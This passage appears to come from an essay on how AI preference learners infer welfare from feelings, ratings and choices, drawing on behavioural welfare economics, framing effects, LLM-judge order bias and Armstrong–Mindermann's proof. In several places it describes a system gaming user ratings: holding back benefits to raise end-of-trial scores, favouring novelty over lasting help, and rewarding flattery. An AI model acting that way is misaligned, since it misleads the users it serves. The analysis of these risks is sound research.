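This equation describes forgetting, not adaptation to a lasting change. If someone receives a guaranteed 10 points on every trial, the sum settles at 10/(1 − 0.61), or about 25.6, and happiness stays higher as long as the points keep coming. For happiness to fall back, the person must also come to expect the points and judge them against that expectation. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that the treadmill could arise this way, but they could not test the idea because the odds in their experiment never changed.

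A later experiment shows a further problem with learning a reward from feelings. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, asked 75 people to bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points they would get if each car won, but they had to learn from experience which car was likelier to win. Participants considered both the points and the chance of winning when they bet, but their happiness depended much more on how surprising it was to win or lose than on how the points compared with what they had expected. In this task, a reward learned from happiness would have largely missed the number of points at stake, which a reward learned from choices would have captured.

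Daswani and Leike go further and define happiness, for an artificial learning agent, as surprise about how well things are going:

happiness = r + γV(after) − V(before)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, γ is a discount on future rewards, and V is the agent's estimate of all the reward still to come, before and after the latest event. Computer scientists call the whole quantity the temporal difference error, and many learning programs use it to update their estimates. In one of the paper's examples, a plane passenger gets a free drink just before she hears that the engines have failed. The reward is positive, but her expectations for the future collapse, so she is unhappy.

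They also prove that an agent with accurate knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does and however large its rewards. Good luck still pleases it and bad luck still disappoints it, but the two cancel out on average. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) derives a related result for the discounted sum of an agent's future prediction errors. If the agent's estimates stay fixed over the sum, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the true value of the agent's future minus the value it expected. A preference learner that added up such feelings would therefore be measuring how much the agent had underestimated its future, and would give a score of zero to an agent that correctly expected an excellent life.

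The data only modestly support this definition of human happiness. Daswani and Leike tested it on 17,658 of the phone players and found an average correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness. The equation from Rutledge and colleagues reached 0.60, and a model in which happiness follows recent rewards reached 0.59. Daswani and Leike call the comparison inconclusive. The average reward in the game was close to zero, so a reward and a pleasant surprise were nearly the same. Rutledge and colleagues also ran a laboratory version with 21 people in which they hid some of the outcomes. There, the model with prediction errors did slightly better than one with plain rewards, explaining 43% of the variation compared with 39%.

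### Why a learner might benefit from habituation

Fading pleasure may be useful to a creature that has to learn. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this idea with simulated agents searching for food on a grid. An agent scored a point for each step it spent on the food square, lost a point on a poisoned square and got nothing elsewhere. The researchers judged the agents by these points but let them learn from a different signal:

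signal = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

In this formula, r is the number of points, Q is what the agent has come to expect from the action, and ρ is a fixed aspiration level. The second term produces habituation, because a reward counts for less once the agent expects it. The third term compares each reward with the aspiration level.

On a small grid where the food stayed in one place, agents that learned from points alone collected an average of 1,322. Adding habituation alone raised the average only to 1,447, but adding comparison alone raised it to 2,097. When an agent's aspiration level is high, every empty square scores below it, so the agent moves on to squares it has not tried.

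Habituation helped more when the food moved from time to time. Plain learners averaged 840 points, habituating learners 1,483, comparing learners 2,669 and learners that did both 2,846. Plain learners valued the old food square so highly that they kept returning after the food had gone. The agents were simple and had no built-in bonus for exploring, so the simulations show that habituation can help a learner, but not that it evolved for this reason.

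Dubey and colleagues treat the signal as a rough proxy for momentary happiness, and by that measure the happiest agents were not the most successful. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets a positive signal of 0.1 from every empty square and will probably never find the food. An observer who judged success by this signal would conclude that the agent was doing well.

### Lasting goods in a learned reward

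In a simple model of adaptation, a feeling equals the current benefit minus the expected benefit, and the expectation moves halfway to the current benefit each period. Suppose someone who expected nothing receives a permanent benefit of 10, such as an assistant that handles her paperwork. At first she feels 10. Her expectation then rises to 5, so she feels 5, and after that 2.5. Her feelings never total more than 20, however long the benefit continues.

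By contrast, a feed could show her something new in each period, worth 6 every time. If she has no expectation about each new item, she feels the full 6.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total over ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting benefit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Feeling about it | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | about 20 |
| Benefit of new items | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
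| Feeling about them | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |

A learner that treats feelings as reward will value the feed three times as highly as the paperwork assistant, although the assistant provides more benefit. This assumes that the novelty doesn't wear off. If she comes to expect something good from the feed as a whole, her pleasure in it will fade too, and the total will approach 12.

In this model, the total feeling always equals the change in expectation divided by the speed of adaptation, which is one half here. If the paperwork assistant disappears after ten years, she feels about −10, then −5, and so on, for a total of about −20. Once her expectations return to where they started, her feelings over the whole period sum to zero, the same total as if she had never had the assistant.

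A system that aims for high ratings at the end of a trial period would also have a reason to hold back benefits early on. Suppose it gives a user benefits of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 over five periods. Her pleasure in the last period is about 3.9. If it had given her 10 in every period, she would have received 50 in total instead of 30, but her pleasure in the last period would have been only 0.6.

A strict hedonist would say the learner has made no mistake, because if only feelings count, the paperwork assistant is worth 20 and the feed 60. But the hedonist would still have to include feelings that the assistant prevents, such as the dread of an unpaid tax bill, which never show up in ratings of the assistant. People who think welfare includes having one's affairs in order, or getting what one wants over a lifetime, will say the learner has missed most of the assistant's benefit.

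A developer who knew how fast the person adapts could correct her ratings. In period three she feels 2.5, and her expectation is half the sum of her earlier feelings, or 7.5. Adding the two gives the true benefit of 10. But her feelings would also be 10, 5 and 2.5 if she never adapted and the benefit halved each period, and the developer could not determine which explanation is true by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

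### Contentment under deprivation

The same arithmetic applies to losses. A permanent loss of 10 feels like −10, then −5, and by the tenth period about −0.02, although the person is still missing the full 10. A preference learner that treats faded distress as recovery would stop helping.

Philosophers discuss this as "adaptive preferences." Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), took the idea from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes they are sour. The fox's preference has adjusted to what is possible without his choosing to change it. Elster contrasted this with people who deliberately shape their desires, as someone taking up a simpler life might.

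The economist Amartya Sen argued that deprived people often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems attainable, so measures of happiness or desire can hide their deprivation. He cited a 1944 survey from Bengal, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were a notably deprived group. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They did not consider their situation unhealthy until a government program gave them something to compare it with.

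Suppose a city uses residents' complaints to train a system that schedules water pipe repairs. People in a district with brown water complained for years and then gave up, while people in a newer district report every drop in pressure. The system would send repair crews to the newer district.

Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake of overestimating harm. Replication Index reports that people without disabilities consistently overestimate how unhappy disabled people are. They picture what they would lose and overlook the friendships, work and meals that would remain. If a wheelchair user says she is content and an observer replies that her preferences have merely adapted, the observer may be wrong about her life. Neither low distress nor an outsider's impression that a life must be bad is strong evidence of whether harm remains.

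### Data that could separate the cases

Measuring the circumstance directly helps with several of these problems. Researchers could use logs to check whether the paperwork assistant still saves three hours a week, and medical examinations to check whether the widows were as healthy as they said. When families in Mexico got concrete floors in place of dirt ones, their children's health improved, and that would have counted as a benefit even if the parents had stopped noticing the floor. But someone must first decide that hours or health matter, so such measurements cannot settle what welfare is.

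Temporarily removing a benefit can show whether the benefit had shrunk or the person had got used to it. In the model, someone who has adapted expects about 9.4 by the fifth period, so she feels −9.4 if the benefit stops. If she never adapts and the benefit has shrunk to 0.6, her feeling only drops from 0.6 to zero. A real test would probably exaggerate the loss, since people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, by a factor of about 1.7 in the estimates that Daswani and Leike use. It would also be unacceptable to take away someone's house or medicine to find out.

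Detecting rescaling requires other data, because a person whose pleasure had lasted while her standards rose would also report a drop when the benefit stopped. Harrison reviews methods in which everyone rates the same thing, such as a short description of a stranger's life or the brightness of a light. If someone rates the same description lower than she did five years ago, her standards have probably risen, though changes in her own life may also affect how she reads it. Researchers can also compare life satisfaction with reports of momentary feelings, assuming that rescaling affects only life satisfaction ratings. Kahneman and Alan Krueger found that life circumstances had similar effects on both, and saw little evidence of rescaling.

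An informative test for adaptive preferences is to widen people's options, which for Elster's fox would mean offering him the grapes. If people who have tried clean water, and know they can keep it, still prefer the old well, their contentment did not depend on lacking an alternative. If they switch, it probably did, although trying clean water may have given them a new preference rather than revealed an old one.

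The user who chats with an AI assistant until 1 a.m. could adapt if she did so every night. After three months, the replies may please her less, and she may no longer notice that she is tired. Her ratings might then settle at 4 out of 5, with no complaints about sleep. Comparing her results on a morning reaction-time test with her results after two weeks of early nights would show whether the tiredness still affected her.

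## Choices that change with the framing

Ratings can change because feelings fade or because people use the scale differently. Many economists prefer to judge welfare by choices, which need no scale. But choices can also change while the options stay the same. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes an experiment with two vacation spots, one of which had more good features and more bad features than the other. People tended to pick that spot when asked which they would prefer, and also when asked which they would cancel.

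The wording of the question is a frame, a feature of the choice situation that changes what people choose but not how much they value the options. A developer who collected answers only to the first question would conclude that people like the spot, rather than dislike it as answers to the second would suggest. The order of a list can also be a frame, and so can the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing.

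### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to draw welfare conclusions from the choices that stay the same across frames. Under their unambiguous choice relation, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on offer. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the relation leaves the two unranked.

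Suppose a woman would pay up to $3 for a mug after hearing a low number and up to $5 after hearing a high one. She buys the mug at $2 in both frames, so she is better off with the mug than with the $2. She never buys it at $6, and at $4 her choice depends on which number she just heard. Bernheim, who developed the approach further in 2016, uses the same two amounts to conclude that owning such an object is worth between $3 and $5 to the person. An analyst therefore cannot say whether buying it for $4 makes her better off. Averaging the two amounts would give a single value of $4, but that assumes the two frames distort her judgment equally in opposite directions.

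A ranking that ran in a circle would be useless as a guide to welfare, because every option would be worse than some other. The unambiguous choice relation avoids this. Suppose it ranked tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea, and someone offered the person all three. She could not choose coffee because tea is available, juice because coffee is available, or tea because juice is available. But she has to choose something, so the circle is impossible. The same argument rules out a circle of any length, provided that people always choose something and that the analyst knows what they would choose from every finite set of options.

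Comparison data for language models usually fail the second condition, since annotators see only two replies at a time. An annotator might pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, which makes the relation circular. If she then sees all three replies together and picks A, she has chosen A when C was available, so A and C become unranked and the circle disappears. A still ranks above B, and B above C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three paired choices would give all three replies the same score, so a developer looking at the scores would not notice the conflict.

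Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their criterion is the most discerning one that never overrules a choice. An analyst who wants to rank more options than their criterion does must therefore declare that some choice was not the best one available.

### Which choices deserve deference

Overruling a choice is sometimes clearly right. American visitors to London sometimes step in front of buses because they look left when the traffic comes from the right, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit. Bernheim therefore divides the evaluation of welfare into two steps. First, the analyst decides which choices deserve deference, leaving out those that rest on a misunderstanding. The analyst then applies the unambiguous choice relation to the remaining choices.

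The first step depends on a distinction between direct and indirect judgments. A direct judgment is about something a person cares about for its own sake, and an indirect judgment is about a means to it. Bernheim's example is Norma, who likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, and she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Her direct judgment about fruit is fine, but her indirect judgment about the boxes is wrong, so someone choosing for her should pick the red one.

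Bernheim argues that behavioral economics has found many faulty indirect judgments and no faulty direct ones. In his view, an economist who thinks that Norma likes apples too much is only disagreeing with her about what makes a good life. This claim depends on treating Norma as the authority on her own ends, which an objective list theorist would not accept.

To call a choice a mistake, Bernheim requires evidence that the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information she had, and that she chooses differently in a setting where she understands them. This avoids the circularity of defining a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences and then inferring those preferences from choices that are not mistakes.

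He and two colleagues, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi, applied this test to financial education. They offered people pairs of investments that paid the same amount but were described differently. For example, $10 growing at 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, comes to about $24, the same as a simple promise of $24 in 15 days. If someone would pay $14 for the first and $18 for the second, the difference is a framing effect. If the person also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has grounds to disregard the $14 and treat $18 as the investment's value to them. The most they could lose by misunderstanding the offer is then $4. In the experiment, a course on compound interest improved people's knowledge and made them value the compounding investments more highly, but it did not improve their welfare overall because they raised their valuations indiscriminately.

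Bernheim's test requires more than a framing effect. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax, and treated purchases under the ordinary tags as mistakes. Bernheim objects that the shoppers knew about the tax, as the researchers' survey showed. Seeing the tax on the tag may have made them think about giving money to the government without necessarily helping them understand the price better.

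Regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake either. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may only have changed her mind, but if she says she thought the box contained bananas, she has identified a mistake. The late-night user who wished the following week that she had gone to bed earlier may also only have changed her mind. Her choice to keep typing would count as a mistake if she had thought it was eleven when it was almost one, and would have stopped had she seen the time.

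### Preferences constructed when needed

Even after this sorting, the remaining choices may conflict. Many economists would take this as a sign that the data still contain mistakes, because they assume that each person already has a single set of preferences. Bernheim doubts that such preferences exist. At any given moment he may be worried about money, pleased about his work, enjoying a glass of wine and annoyed by a mosquito bite, without having any overall feeling about how he is doing. He weighs these things only when he has to choose or answer a question, and the weights may depend on what the situation brings to mind. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference.

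On this view, the woman with the mug may have no true valuation between $3 and $5, in which case the range fully describes her preferences. Bernheim still gives choices priority over other constructed judgments, such as reports of happiness, because a person making a choice is trying to select what is best for her, as is an adviser choosing on her behalf.

Bernheim then shows that the unambiguous choice relation is the only ranking that meets three requirements. The ranking must not contain cycles. It must place x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. And it must never rank a choice that merits deference below an available alternative, because an analyst with evidence that the choice was a mistake should have excluded it in the first step.

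*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the judgments used to train language models are constructed in this way, and that some reflect no preference at all. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the assistant offered to help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered to mean the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

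The most extreme case was a pair of requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, which one annotator rated 100 and 0. The second request was worded in terms of maximizing power output, so a hurried reader might have mistaken it for an ordinary engineering task. The two ratings alone cannot show whether this happened. If it did, it would be a misunderstanding in Bernheim's terms, and the rating should not count. If the annotator understood both requests and the wording changed which considerations came to mind, both ratings would deserve deference.

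### Preferences from one choice per person

Applying the unambiguous choice relation requires knowing what the same person would choose in different frames, but most datasets contain only one choice per person. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how much an analyst can still learn about a group from such data.

Their running example is a company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Under an opt-in policy, the company may use the data only if a customer agrees, and 40% agree. Under an opt-out policy, it may use the data unless the customer objects, and 65% let it do so. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

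1. Frame separability: the default does not affect which outcome a customer prefers.
2. Frame exogeneity: the customers under the two policies do not differ in how they would respond to each policy, as when the company assigns policies at random.
3. The consistency principle: a customer who would make the same choice under both policies prefers what she chooses.
4. Frame monotonicity: the default either has no effect on a customer or draws her toward it. Nobody shares her data only when she has to opt in.

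Under opt-in, the 40% who agree are going against the default. By the fourth assumption, they would also share under opt-out, so they are consistent. Under opt-out, the 35% who object are also going against the default, and they would keep their data private under opt-in too. Because the opt-in and opt-out groups are comparable, the analyst can add these shares and find that 40% + 35% = 75% of customers choose consistently. Among them, 40/75, or about 53%, prefer to share.

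The remaining 25% go along with either default, so their choices give no evidence of their preferences. The proportion of all customers who prefer to share their data could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if everyone in this group would rather keep it private, to 65%, if everyone in it would rather share. Collecting more choices of the same kind would not narrow this range.

The result is considerably weaker without the fourth assumption, because some customers may reject whatever the company has preselected. They would be counted in both the 40% under one policy and the 35% under the other, which pulls the estimate for consistent customers toward one half. Since the estimate is above one half, the true share among consistent customers must be at least 53%. For the whole population, the range widens to between 5% and 100%. Most people could even choose one option under every default while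 most people prefer the other.

One way to learn about people who follow the default is to help some of them choose more carefully. Suppose the company gives a random half of its customers a simpler settings page, and among them 45% share under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. With the simpler page, 95% of customers choose consistently, up from 75%, and 45% consistently choose to share, up from 40%. So only a quarter of the additional consistent customers (5 of 20 percentage points) prefer to share, compared with just over half of those who chose consistently with the original page (40 of 75).

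Goldin and Reck applied the method to retirement saving at a large American health care and insurance firm, which switched from opt-in to opt-out enrollment in April 1998. Of the employees hired under opt-in, 49.1% joined the pension plan, compared with 85.9% of those hired under opt-out. By the same calculation, 63.2% of employees would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to enroll. Among all employees, the share who preferred to enroll is between 49.1% and 85.9%.

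To narrow the range, Goldin and Reck looked at which employees chose consistently. Groups with more consistent choosers also preferred enrolling more strongly, so the 77.7% probably overstates the preference among employees who followed the default. Assuming that consistent and inconsistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race had the same preferences, Goldin and Reck estimated that 75% of all employees preferred to enroll. Assuming instead that employees overcame the default only if enough was at stake for them, they estimated 69%. Choosing between these figures requires a theory of why people follow defaults, but both imply that most employees wanted the pension.

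The estimates also fit what the employees did later. The groups with the weakest preference for enrolling were the most likely to leave within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions. That suggests they had a sensible reason to stay out. But these groups were also young and poorly paid, and Goldin and Reck accept that some employees may have stayed out because they were impatient.

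### The order of two replies

An annotator who compares two replies also chooses within a frame, since one reply has to come first. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) summarizes older research on human surveys, which found that people favor the last options more often than the first and that the effects are generally modest. Bernheim cites evidence that voters, by contrast, favor the names at the top of the ballot.

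Most of the recent measurements concern language models that developers use as judges in place of human annotators. They show how well the four assumptions hold in such data, but they are not evidence about human welfare. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI annotators agreed with human choices 63.03% of the time when the human-preferred reply came first, and 69.30% of the time when the same reply came second. If order only ever shifted verdicts toward the second reply, Goldin and Reck's calculation implies that 63.03% + 30.70%, or about 94%, of the verdicts did not depend on order. Of those, about 67% matched the human choice.

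That pull does not always go in one direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted how often three models changed their verdict on pairs of machine-written summaries when the order changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs, favoring whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one, with no clear pattern in the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 142 pairs, but it favored whichever summary came second in 68 of them and whichever came first in 38. Frame monotonicity is a good approximation for the first model and clearly fails for the second.

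An average effect near zero can hide choices that depend on the order of the options. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model compared pairs of political statements in both orders. In one set of comparisons, its average lean toward either position was almost zero, yet 8.5% of its verdicts changed with the order, so the changes must have largely canceled out. Random variation doesn't explain most of them, because the model picked the same winner 98.6% of the time when the researchers repeated an identical request. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) similarly reports that an instruction favoring the second position reduced a Qwen model's net lean toward the first reply from 23.5 to 1.8 percentage points, partly because the model more often chose whichever reply came second.

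Developers can randomize which reply comes first, which guarantees frame exogeneity. Separability is also easy to accept for order, since hardly anyone cares whether the better reply was on the left. But randomizing does not remove the effect of order from the data. Goldin and Reck point out that if a referendum has two possible wordings, giving each to half of the voters pulls the total toward 50%. The same happens when a developer shuffles the replies and pools the votes.

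In the table, annotators choose between replies A and B, and half of them see A first. Both rows have the same pooled result. The last two columns show two ways of correcting for order.

| A's share when shown first | A's share when shown second | Pooled share | Bradley–Terry with an order term | Consistent annotators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 66% | 75% |

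The last column uses Goldin and Reck's formula. In the second row, 30% choose A even when it comes second and 10% choose B even when A comes first, so 40% of annotators are consistent and three-quarters of them prefer A. The second-to-last column uses a different correction, which *DIAL* (2026) describes in a review of earlier work. The developer adds a fixed number of points to whichever reply comes first, estimates that number along with the scores, and then removes it. This treats each annotator as noisy and equally sensitive to order, whereas Goldin and Reck assume that some people follow the frame and others ignore it. A developer who pools the votes gives A the same lead in both rows, 0.41 points. Counting only consistent annotators would give A a lead of 0.51 in the first row and 1.10 in the second.

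Goldin and Reck's formula could also mislead here if annotators often click the wrong reply. Someone who means to pick the first reply but clicks the second looks like a consistent chooser who went against the frame. Showing some annotators the same pair twice in the same order would show how common these mistakes are. Showing them the pair again in reverse order would test monotonicity, although people who remember their first answer may repeat it.

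### Length and flattery

Length and tone are harder to interpret than order. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that people comparing replies had a consistent but modest tendency to choose longer ones. The chosen replies also expressed slightly more joy and love, and the rejected ones slightly more anger. Length and tone were not randomly assigned in these data, so people may have chosen the longer replies because they contained more useful information.

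A developer could separate the two by writing a short and a padded version of each reply. A randomly chosen half of the annotators would compare a padded A with a short B, and the other half would compare a short A with a padded B. The developer could do the same with flattery by adding a compliment to one reply or the other. Because the assignment is random, frame exogeneity would hold, and any difference in how often the two groups choose A would be an effect of the padding or the compliment.

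Randomizing cannot establish the other three assumptions. Frame separability fails if annotators care about the padding itself, as when a beginner benefits from an extra explanation or an expert resents the time it takes. Monotonicity fails if annotators respond in opposite directions, as that beginner and expert would, or as two people might if a compliment pleased one and made the other suspicious. The consistency principle fails if something other than length or flattery misleads people in both versions, such as a confident tone that hides an error.

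Even if all four assumptions hold, the consistent choices may be unrepresentative. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the order of two replies affects AI judges most when the replies are close in quality. If human annotators behave similarly, keeping only the consistent comparisons would leave mostly easy ones, and a reward model would learn little about the close cases.

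Dropping inconsistent people also changes the results. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the gap may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But the inconsistent annotators, like the employees who followed the pension default, seem to hold different opinions as well as less stable ones. A developer who removes them gives more weight to the judgments of the consistent annotators.

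### Rankings with gaps

Critics can object that the unambiguous choice relation will often rank few replies, because it requires that a person never pick the worse reply and people's choices are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone picks a reply with a three-point lead about 95% of the time. The chance that she never picks the worse reply is about 36% over 20 comparisons and 0.6% over 100. If every slip counts, collecting more data makes the relation rank fewer replies, even as the evidence that one is better grows. A developer would have to treat rare reversals as slips and exclude them in the first step, which requires a rule for how rare a reversal must be.

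Conflicts between frames can also leave the most important comparison unranked. Suppose the late-night user would choose an eleven o'clock bedtime if asked in the afternoon, but chooses to keep typing when eleven comes. If she understands the consequences both times, the relation cannot rank going to bed at eleven against staying up to type. It could still rank an assistant that gives her correct train times above one that gives her wrong ones, assuming she would choose the accurate assistant at any hour.

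Bernheim accepts that the relation may rank few options where inconsistencies are common. He thinks an analyst should then admit ignorance or return to the first step and look for evidence of misunderstanding. He also points out that a wide disagreement between frames sometimes matters less than expected. In a study of pension defaults, employees behaved as if opting out were an extreme burden, while most explanations of their behavior imply that the real burden is small. The researchers' conclusions about the best default hardly depended on which view they took, because the burden counts only for employees who actually opt out, and those employees mostly behaved as if it were small.

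A preference learner has to send one of two replies even when the relation leaves them unranked, and a reward model gives each a score. The developer can at least keep a range of scores for each reply, with one score for each frame that merits deference, and let the system ask the user or leave her existing settings alone when the ranges overlap. This would be slower and sometimes annoying, but it would not treat a framing effect as a preference.

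### Biases that appear in every frame

The relation can also have the opposite problem and rank options when people's choices don't justify a ranking. If a bias affects people equally in every frame the analyst observes, their choices will be consistent but still wrong. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, when either one can be the default. Some would take the smaller payment under both defaults because they overvalue the present. The method would record this as a preference for the smaller payment, just as ordinary revealed preference analysis would.

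Annotators could make the same kind of error if confident prose impresses them more than accurate content. They would choose the confident reply regardless of its position or padding, so changing the order or padding would not expose the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point about annotators' instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each can apply that reading consistently and pass every test of order and wording.

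Bernheim is skeptical of biases that supposedly operate everywhere. Suppose a man never orders salad, and an economist claims that he really prefers it but always acts out of habit. If he would not choose the salad in any setting, Bernheim sees no reason to believe that he would be better off with it by his own judgment. This is a good reply to someone who can point to no contrary behavior at all, but it does not help a developer whose data contain only two display orders. A bias that appears in both orders might vanish if annotators had time to check the facts, so it makes sense to collect choices made under that condition too.

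More data will not always separate what people want from their mistakes, because the same choices may fit several accounts of both. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that this can happen within a single model of imperfect choice, even when the analyst observes choices from every possible menu.

### Warmth as a frame or a good

All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what counts as a frame. If a warm tone is a frame, a developer should remove its influence from the reward. But if people value warmth in a reply, removing its influence would make the assistant worse for them.

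Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature belongs to the experience of an option or to the act of choosing it. A car's color belongs to the experience, because the car is red whoever picks it. A reply's position on the screen belongs to the act of choosing, because it matters only to the person comparing replies. Warmth and length belong to the experience, because the user reads the same text however the reply was selected. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) adds that if people also care about how they come to choose, their choices may no longer show what an outsider should choose for them.

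The test is inconclusive for flattery, because a compliment can be both pleasant and misleading. A user whose assistant calls her travel plan brilliant may enjoy the praise and overlook a connection that leaves her eight minutes to change trains. Bernheim allows analysts to treat a feature as part of the frame when it demonstrably confuses people about their options. A developer could check for such confusion by giving annotators warm and neutral versions of the same faulty plan and asking whether the connection would work. If more of them miss the problem in the warm version, their preference for that version rests partly on a misunderstanding and should not count in full.

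Annotators who fully understand the plan might still mistake the compliment for an assessment of it. Some people value praise only because they think it reflects a judgment of their work. The developer could tell annotators that the assistant praises every plan it receives, then let them choose again. Any who no longer want the compliment had misunderstood it. If others still want it, they are choosing warmth for its own sake, and Bernheim's framework gives the developer no reason to overrule them.

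## Why behavior alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Bernheim's method of sorting choices needs evidence from outside the choice, such as a failed test on compound interest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such evidence, no amount of logged behavior is enough for a system to work out what people want and where they go wrong.

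### Planners and rewards

A person can be modeled as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into behavior, including the person's skill, habits, false beliefs and weakness of will. The result is her policy π, a list of what she does in every situation. A planner p and a reward function R form a compatible pair for π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with this planner and these wants would behave exactly as she does.

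Armstrong and Mindermann assume the best case, in which the observer already knows the whole policy. Even so, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. One such planner, p, ignores its input and always outputs π. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the behavior does not rule out any reward function.

Other ambiguities in reward learning are less serious than uncertainty about the planner. Adding a constant to every score does not change which choice is best, and an observer could resolve most of the other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Uncertainty about the planner can remain no matter how many environments the observer sees. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

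### Why simplicity does not help

The planner in the proof seems implausible, since nobody believes that a person would act the same way whatever she wanted. Scientists usually deal with such explanations by preferring simpler ones, as when they fit a straight line to a row of points that infinitely many curves also pass through. That approach works here only if the simplest pair that fits the behavior is also the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be.

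| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs her actual policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she wants least |

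To see why these pairs are simple, suppose the shortest program for the true pair takes a million bits. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function gives a program for her policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any pair in the table. If these additions take 500 bits in total, each absurd pair needs at most 1,000,500 bits. The same argument works starting from any compatible pair, including the simplest, so a preference for simplicity can penalize the absurd pairs by at most 500 bits.

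An observer also cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then plans as p would. Given −R, it flips the signs back and produces p(R), the behavior that the observer saw. The pair (−p, −R) adds only two minus signs to (p, R), but a system that relied on it would work to give the person the opposite of what she wants.

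Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true pair of preferences and decision process is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to include how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A person's policy includes these effects, but nothing in it marks them as errors. People from different cultures disagree about which effects are errors, and the same person sometimes gives different answers when the questions come in a different order.

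Adjusting the measure of simplicity does not help much. A programmer could invent a computer language in which the true pair has the shortest description, but would need to know the true pair first. Penalizing slow programs fails because a little extra code lets the absurd pairs run about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but it would admit others that use one absurd pair in some situations and another elsewhere.

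### How badly a guess could turn out

An assistant that cannot identify a person's reward function still has to act. Its regret is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy it follows, both judged by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

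Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. Under the opposite reward function, −R, the worst policy becomes the best. Measured by R, the assistant's regret under R is how far its policy falls below the best one, and its regret under −R is how far its policy is above the worst one. The two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

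For example, an assistant could end a conversation at 11 p.m., midnight or 1 a.m. If the user values these endings at 1, 0 and −1, stopping at 1 a.m. has a regret of 2. If she values them at −1, 0 and 1, stopping at 11 p.m. has a regret of 2. Stopping at midnight limits the regret to 1 in both cases, which is half the maximum and the best the assistant can guarantee.

The bound is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones that no human has. The theorem does not imply that the worst case is likely, or that existing assistants perform this badly. A developer with good grounds for excluding −R can avoid the bound, but those grounds must come from something other than behavior. The result does not affect prediction, because all compatible pairs predict the same actions. A traffic forecaster can therefore use any of them. The choice of pair matters once a system is used to give people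 more of what the reward function scores highly.

### Three accounts of one late night

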